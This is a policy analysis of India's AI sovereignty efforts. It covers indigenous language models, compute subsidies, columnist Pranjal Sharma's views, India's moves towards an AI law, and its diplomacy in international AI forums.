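The ministerial list that ANI reported in July 2026 includes Sarvam's two language models, which have 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It also includes a speech-to-speech model from Gnani.AI and several multilingual models from BharatGen, a group of Indian universities and institutes led by IIT Bombay. An early BharatGen model, Param 1, has only 2.9 billion parameters. Indian languages make up 25% of its training data, compared with 0.01% for Meta's Llama, according to Wadhwani Foundation's *India's pragmatic path to large language models (LLMs)*.

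More models followed in November. According to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026), Soket's EKA-1 covers English and all 22 languages listed in India's constitution, and is meant for mathematics, coding and work as an agent. ZenteiQ's two Dhīr models, with 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, are small enough to run on a phone without an internet connection, so they may protect users from a cut-off better than a much larger model on someone else's servers.

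The government launched Chariot-1, a language model and a speech generator, on 26 November. Language models process text in pieces called tokens. Systems designed mainly for English tend to break Indian words into many tokens, which takes more computing time. Chariot's developers saw that Indian scripts have many equivalent letters, so they mapped 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto 350 shared ones. This lets a model more easily apply what it learns in one language to another.

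In IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), the developers report using up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's system for Indian text and getting results 5% to 8% better in Indian languages for the same compute. If those gains hold up elsewhere, they are worth more to India than a slightly lower GPU price, because the method is open source and every developer can use it.

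Neither of the November announcements gives scores against leading foreign models, so neither shows how far behind India is. Takshashila wrote in February 2026 that the best reasoning models still came from American and Chinese laboratories. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar argues that the usual tests don't reflect India's needs, according to Business Today's *India must move beyond English to lead in AI* (2026). He has a point about languages, and Sarvam has published its own test for Indian speech recognition, as ThePrint reports. But a developer should not be the only one to design the tests for its models, and a test of Hindi speech is a poor measure of ability in coding or mathematics.

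There is also little evidence about who uses the models. In September 2026, Pratyush Kumar said that Sarvam handled 400 million API calls a day and had processed 350 million minutes of voice AI in a year, according to Business Standard's *India will lead in AI adoption, scale over next decade* (2026). An API call is a single request from one program to another, and one conversation can produce many, so the number of calls doesn't show how many people use Sarvam. The IT company HCLTech has invested about $234 million in Sarvam.

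Official figures for the GPU pool are also a poor guide. The government told Parliament in July 2026 that it had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, which would cover only six or seven runs like the one above. But Takshashila had put the compute subsidy at over Rs 1,100 crore in February. That is almost Rs 1,200 for each approved hour, many times what the suppliers charge, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or measure something else.

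Sarvam has also announced a service that runs other developers' open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan think it is fair to ask whether a company with state support should do this, but they blame the policies that shaped its choices. The service would be compatible with Sharma's definition of sovereignty, but the argument about bias in his DeepSeek column counts against it.

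### The size of the gap

An H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so a pool of 38,000 would need roughly 50 megawatts. Google is planning a 1-gigawatt AI hub in Visakhapatnam, according to PIB, which would have about twenty times the power of the national pool. The hub would also exceed the 960 megawatts that PIB gave in February 2026 as the capacity of all India's data centres, although PIB gave a total of nearly 1,500 megawatts in its June paper. Google could use much of its hub for one model, while the Mission divides its pool among hundreds of projects.

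In his September 2026 Business Standard column, *Data centres need a green growth plan*, Sharma calls it "pointless and paradoxical" to halt the growth of data centres because they use a lot of water and power. He wants companies to plan for sustainability from the design stage, and he welcomes commitments of more than $90 billion, which he sees as cementing India's role as a digital hub for Asia.

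Sharma does not mention in the column who will own the data centres. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have made some of the largest commitments, and he had earlier reported foreign control of India's data centres as a weakness in *India Innovates*. The two positions are compatible if he thinks foreign data centres are better than none, or that India can set conditions for them, but he makes neither argument in the column.

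### What should India build?

The most ambitious option is to build models that match the world's best. Hari Balaji of the consulting firm EY told Singh that India should give its subsidised GPUs to "a few deserving players", because scale brings disproportionate gains in frontier models. Sarvam's other co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, who has a commercial interest in home-built models, makes a political case for them. In Business Today's *India's ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026), he compares India's export of data and import of intelligence to the colonial trade in raw cotton and finished cloth. His comparison is close to Sharma's warning about "data colonisation".

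Money is the main obstacle. Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* points out that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $91 billion on capital investments in 2025. At that rate, it spends the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget in about five days. The ambitious option would look better if foreign governments began to deny India access to the best models, or if an Indian model came close to the leading models on tests that its developer had not designed. Methods like Chariot's could narrow the gap, but a richer competitor can copy an open method and run it on more chips.

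Ajay Kumar, a former civil servant who wrote *AI Nation*, wants India to follow the leaders in AI at lower cost. According to a review in The Week, he wants the country to adapt existing language models to its own priorities and to use ordinary processors as well as GPUs. This avoids paying to repeat published work, but it depends on others continuing to publish and on the latest open models staying close to the best closed ones. Kumar warns that by the time a nation catches up in one technology, the frontier has moved on. His approach works best where a year-old model is good enough, which is probably true of translation but may not be true of cyber defence.

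Takshashila doubts that India can build everything itself and would prioritise open tools and wide use. In its example of an app that identifies crop pests, a specialised model trained on local data provides the knowledge, and a small language model lets a farmer talk to the app in her own language. Missing data limits such an app, and a larger language model would not supply it. Takshashila also wants publicly funded models to be open and easy for developers to find and use.

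Current demand supports this view. The consultant Singh interviewed said that more than 60% of start-ups asking for GPUs want them for inference, and Sarvam evidently expects customers for foreign open models. But demand in normal times is weak evidence of what would be needed in an emergency, because few customers pay extra for a supplier that nobody can cut off until they have experienced a cutoff like Nayara's.

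India could combine these approaches. *India's Foundational Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model Ambitions* (Palit and Kaur, 2026) calls Indian language models a strategic imperative but recommends building up to them in stages, with open-source collaboration and private partners. The Mission already does something similar by funding both large and small models. But it may spread a small budget so widely that the large models remain uncompetitive and the small ones lack data.

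In his published work, Sharma sides with those who want India to have its own models and plenty of computing power. He would probably reject the part of Takshashila's plan that accepts an American laboratory's model where it is the best choice. It is unclear from his work whether he would pay for a frontier model or settle for a fast follower. His praise for Sarvam is consistent with both positions, since its 105-billion-parameter model, trained in India, is a real achievement but much smaller than the largest models. The call for affordable access, if it is his, and his earlier books suggest that he favours wide use.

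## Regulation, innovation and India's role in international AI forums

Sharma has published less about how governments should regulate AI than about why India should build it. His clearest remarks on regulation are in two Business Standard columns, from August 2024 and January 2025. In both, he mainly reports what governments and research firms were doing and adds a few sentences of opinion.

### What Sharma has said about rules

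The August 2024 column, *NSAs weigh in on tech tieup*, is about the Technology Security Initiative, an agreement between India and the United Kingdom to work together on AI, telecoms, chips and other fields. The two countries' national security advisers led the negotiations, which Sharma took as a sign of a wider change. Governments had mostly left technology partnerships to business unless the technology was restricted or had military uses, he wrote, but now they had "decided to lead the way". He predicted that governments would drive cooperation between "like-minded democracies" and monitor companies developing powerful AI tools, because such tools could harm national security.

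Sharma did not specify what he meant by monitoring, which could range from reading a company's safety reports to licensing its models. He predicted monitoring rather than recommending it, though nothing in the column suggests that he disapproved. He mentioned citizens' safety only in passing.

Sharma is more trusting of Western governments in the column than in *India Innovates*. In 2024, he presented the British agreement, and a similar one with the United States, as a promising new model. In *The India-United Kingdom Technology and Security Initiative*, Chaudhuri, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025) wanted the British agreement to be more strategic, with the two countries producing new technologies together. Joint production would suit Sharma's definition of sovereignty, which does not require ownership.

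Sharma's strongest call for regulation concerns biotechnology. In *Marking out multidimensional technology risks world faces in 2025*, he warned that without "comprehensive global guidelines" some organisations might ignore ethics, and he called it crucial to set and enforce limits. In the same column, he treated AI regulation as a danger to business. He wrote that regulatory scrutiny of generative AI would "pose a serious risk to service providers and users", and quoted a warning from the research firm Forrester that unprepared companies could face investigations and fines. His example was the EU's AI Act. He expected its rules for general-purpose models to apply from June 2025, but they took effect that August.

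Sharma may believe that biotechnology needs firmer limits than AI, though the two are hard to separate if AI can help people design biological agents. He may instead have been following his sources, since his section on biotechnology comes from a World Economic Forum report on global dangers and his section on AI comes from a Forrester report on the financial risks of investing in technology.

His other remarks are vaguer. In an interview about *The Next New*, summarised in The Brand Called You's *Pranjal Sharma, Author, 'The Next New'*, he compared technology to fire and electricity, which people must harness, contain and channel. The comparison could support binding rules, since compulsory wiring standards help make electricity safe at home, but nothing in the summary indicates that he drew that conclusion. In the excerpt from *India Innovates*, Sharma writes that AI is evolving so fast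 that policymakers must be "on high alert", but he proposes no AI law.

In his March 2025 column, *A New Way to Measure Digital Capability*, Sharma welcomed an index from the Delhi think tank ICRIER that ranked India eighth of 32 countries for digitalisation, behind the US, China, Singapore, South Korea, Denmark, the UK and Germany. He added that developing countries have most of the world's internet users and are moving into "the mainstream of digital innovation". In the opening paragraphs, he does not use this to argue that they deserve more say over AI rules.

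The summary of the July 2026 column on local control and innovation does not indicate a position. The column appeared a month after the US government restricted access to advanced AI. According to Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026), that restriction made warnings of "technological colonisation" more credible. Sharma has made no known statement on the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), the G20's work on AI or the AI summits.

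### From voluntary guidelines towards a law

Indian policy was unsettled when Sharma wrote the 2024 column. The American think tank Carnegie Endowment (2024) conducted seventeen interviews with officials, executives, lawyers and researchers, and found that the government had alternated between a hands-off approach and direct intervention since 2022. In March 2024, for example, the technology ministry told platforms to get its permission before releasing undertested AI models, then dropped the requirement two weeks later.

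In November 2025, the ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines, which list "innovation over restraint" as one of their seven principles. The committee that drafted them decided that India did not yet need a general AI law, because existing laws already covered many of the risks. Cloning someone's voice to steal money is still fraud, and a company that feeds personal data into a model must still obey data protection law. For other risks, the committee recommended voluntary measures such as industry codes and technical standards, along with a national database of AI incidents. It also proposed a governance group to coordinate ministries and an expert committee to advise it.

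This approach depends on the existing laws being in force. Parliament passed a data protection act in 2023, but the government issued the detailed rules only in November 2025 and gave companies eighteen months to comply with most of them.

The government has since made some AI rules compulsory. In February 2026, it defined synthetic content in law and ordered platforms such as X and Instagram to remove such content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). It has also proposed labels that stay visible throughout a video. In July, the IT ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said existing law had been adequate for the first problems with AI, but it was probably time for separate legislation.

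The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, went further in October. He promised a consultation paper on AI safety within a month and said industry would have to take primary responsibility for tackling the risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). On 23 October, he said AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, though the consultation was still weeks away. The law's contents are still undecided. Vaishnaw wants a "techno-legal solution", which could mean anything from hidden marks in AI-generated images to compulsory safety tests.

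### Light rules or binding ones?

Dhall (2025), a former acting head of India's competition regulator, argued in the Financial Express that India should not let regulation obstruct AI's early development. He quoted the chief executive of Niti Aayog, the government's policy think tank, as saying that nations that "harness AI responsibly" will lead the next century. The quotation is awkward for his case because supporters of regulation could also cite the word "responsibly".

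Carnegie India (2024) recommended a more useful test. Because private companies drive AI, the government should assess how likely the market is to fail before it regulates. A company that sells a bad translation app will lose customers even without regulation. But the victim of a deepfake is usually not a customer of the company whose tool produced it, so that company has little commercial reason to protect her, which economists would call a market failure. The test therefore supports light regulation of the translation app and binding rules for the deepfake tool.

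Vaishnaw argues that citizens need more protection. He said on 8 October that people believe deepfakes and "get lured into doing wrong things". International experience also suggests that voluntary rules are easy to ignore. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, attributes the weak implementation of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics partly to a lack of enforcement.

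Aneja (2026), in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, wants India to measure AI's effects properly and evaluate systems independently. If participation is voluntary, a company can refuse an outside evaluation or withhold a bad result, so her proposal would work better if it had some legal force.

Deepfakes alone are a weak reason for a general AI law, because the government has already regulated them through its existing IT rules. A better reason would be a harm that those rules do not cover, such as a welfare office's software wrongly cutting off a family's food rations. An industry code would not bind the welfare office either. Manish's criticism of Sharma on police facial recognition raises a similar problem.

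Sharma takes neither side in his published statements. He expected governments to monitor AI companies, but he also described regulatory scrutiny as a risk to them and their users. His argument for sovereignty could support either side. A binding law could give India more control over foreign companies, for instance by requiring them to give notice before they cut off an Indian customer. It could also hurt Indian developers, since Google can spread the cost of compliance over far more customers than Sarvam can.

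### What India did in the forums

India took the chair of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in November 2022, according to the Observer Research Foundation (ORF). Fifteen members had launched the partnership in 2020 to turn ideas about responsible AI into practical projects, and it had 29 members by the time India became chair. At a summit in New Delhi in December 2023, all 29 adopted a declaration that supported trustworthy AI and made agriculture a priority for joint work. In July 2024, the partnership merged with the AI programme of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

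India also held the G20 presidency in 2023, and its main digital success there was a framework for digital public infrastructure rather than for AI. Ministers agreed the framework in Bengaluru that August. It covers shared systems, such as digital identity and payments, on which anyone can build services. GMF's *The G20 Gathers* calls this a signature initiative of India's presidency, and it drew attention to India's own systems, known as the India Stack. Every G20 member accepted the whole text except one paragraph, a chair's summary, according to the G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023). On AI, the ministers backed a "pro-innovation" approach that also took account of risks, as Carnegie Endowment noted.

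Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris AI Action Summit with the French president in February 2025. About sixty countries, including India and China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. Takshashila Institution's *Pathways to AI Sovereignty for India* welcomed the statement's plan for a platform that would support public-interest AI projects and help transfer technology to developing countries.

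A year later, India hosted the fourth summit in the series and the first in the Global South. Deccan Herald reported that more than 500,000 people visited. Modi presented a vision for AI that included both "national sovereignty" and "accountable governance", according to PMIndia (2026), but listing both does not settle how to reconcile them.

Eighty-eight countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. The declaration and the projects it promotes, such as a charter on wider access to AI resources, are voluntary. Several AI companies, including Sarvam, made separate voluntary commitments to share findings on how people use AI and to improve tests in more languages.

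India persuaded the two governments that had refused to sign in Paris to sign in New Delhi, but it asked little of them. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI at the New Delhi summit. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a shift in focus there from AI's hazards to spreading its benefits. Governments can agree on benefits much more easily than on limits for their own companies.

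### Sovereignty and shared rules

A country that wants control of its own models also needs other countries to accept common standards. Suppose Sarvam wants to sell a medical speech model to a hospital in Germany. Unless the EU recognises Indian safety tests, Sarvam must pay to test the model again under European rules. In return for recognition, the EU would probably expect India to accept European tests, and India would lose some of its freedom to set its own tests.

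Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, argue that international standards, along with data, chip supply chains and open-source software, "resist enclosure" by governments. Brookings (2026) similarly concludes that no country can separate itself entirely from AI's global foundations. Carnegie Endowment (2026) treats sovereignty as a spectrum and suggests "managed interdependence" as a middle way, in which a country seeks more control over some parts of AI than others. Sharma's definition allows for this approach, but his claim that India needs strong capabilities in every field is harder to reconcile with it.

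Shared rules would relieve Sharma's main fear only if they stopped governments from cutting off services. The EU had accepted the GPAI, G20 and Paris texts alongside India before it sanctioned Nayara, and none of them prevented the sanctions. A binding promise to keep civilian services running would offer more protection, but governments value sanctions and would insist on exceptions for national security. India might want such exceptions too, since it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps on security grounds in 2020.

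Technical standards are a more realistic goal. India influenced the G20's work on digital public infrastructure because it already ran systems that other countries could copy. For AI, it might offer tests for languages that American and Chinese developers neglect. Hindustan Times' *Unique opportunity for India to cement new global model of AI governance* (2026) lists India's linguistic diversity among its advantages in shaping global rules. Building its own models would help India design these tests, because its developers would know from experience which ones catch real failures.

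Sharma's 2024 prediction points towards smaller groups. A club of "like-minded democracies" would exclude China, which signed the Paris and New Delhi texts. Takshashila also favours working with like-minded partners, naming the EU, Japan and Australia, to secure reliable access to AI. A small group could probably agree on more detailed rules than 88 signatories could. But Nayara lost its software support because of EU sanctions. Sharma does not explain in his columns or the excerpt how India should write rules with governments that he also considers a threat.
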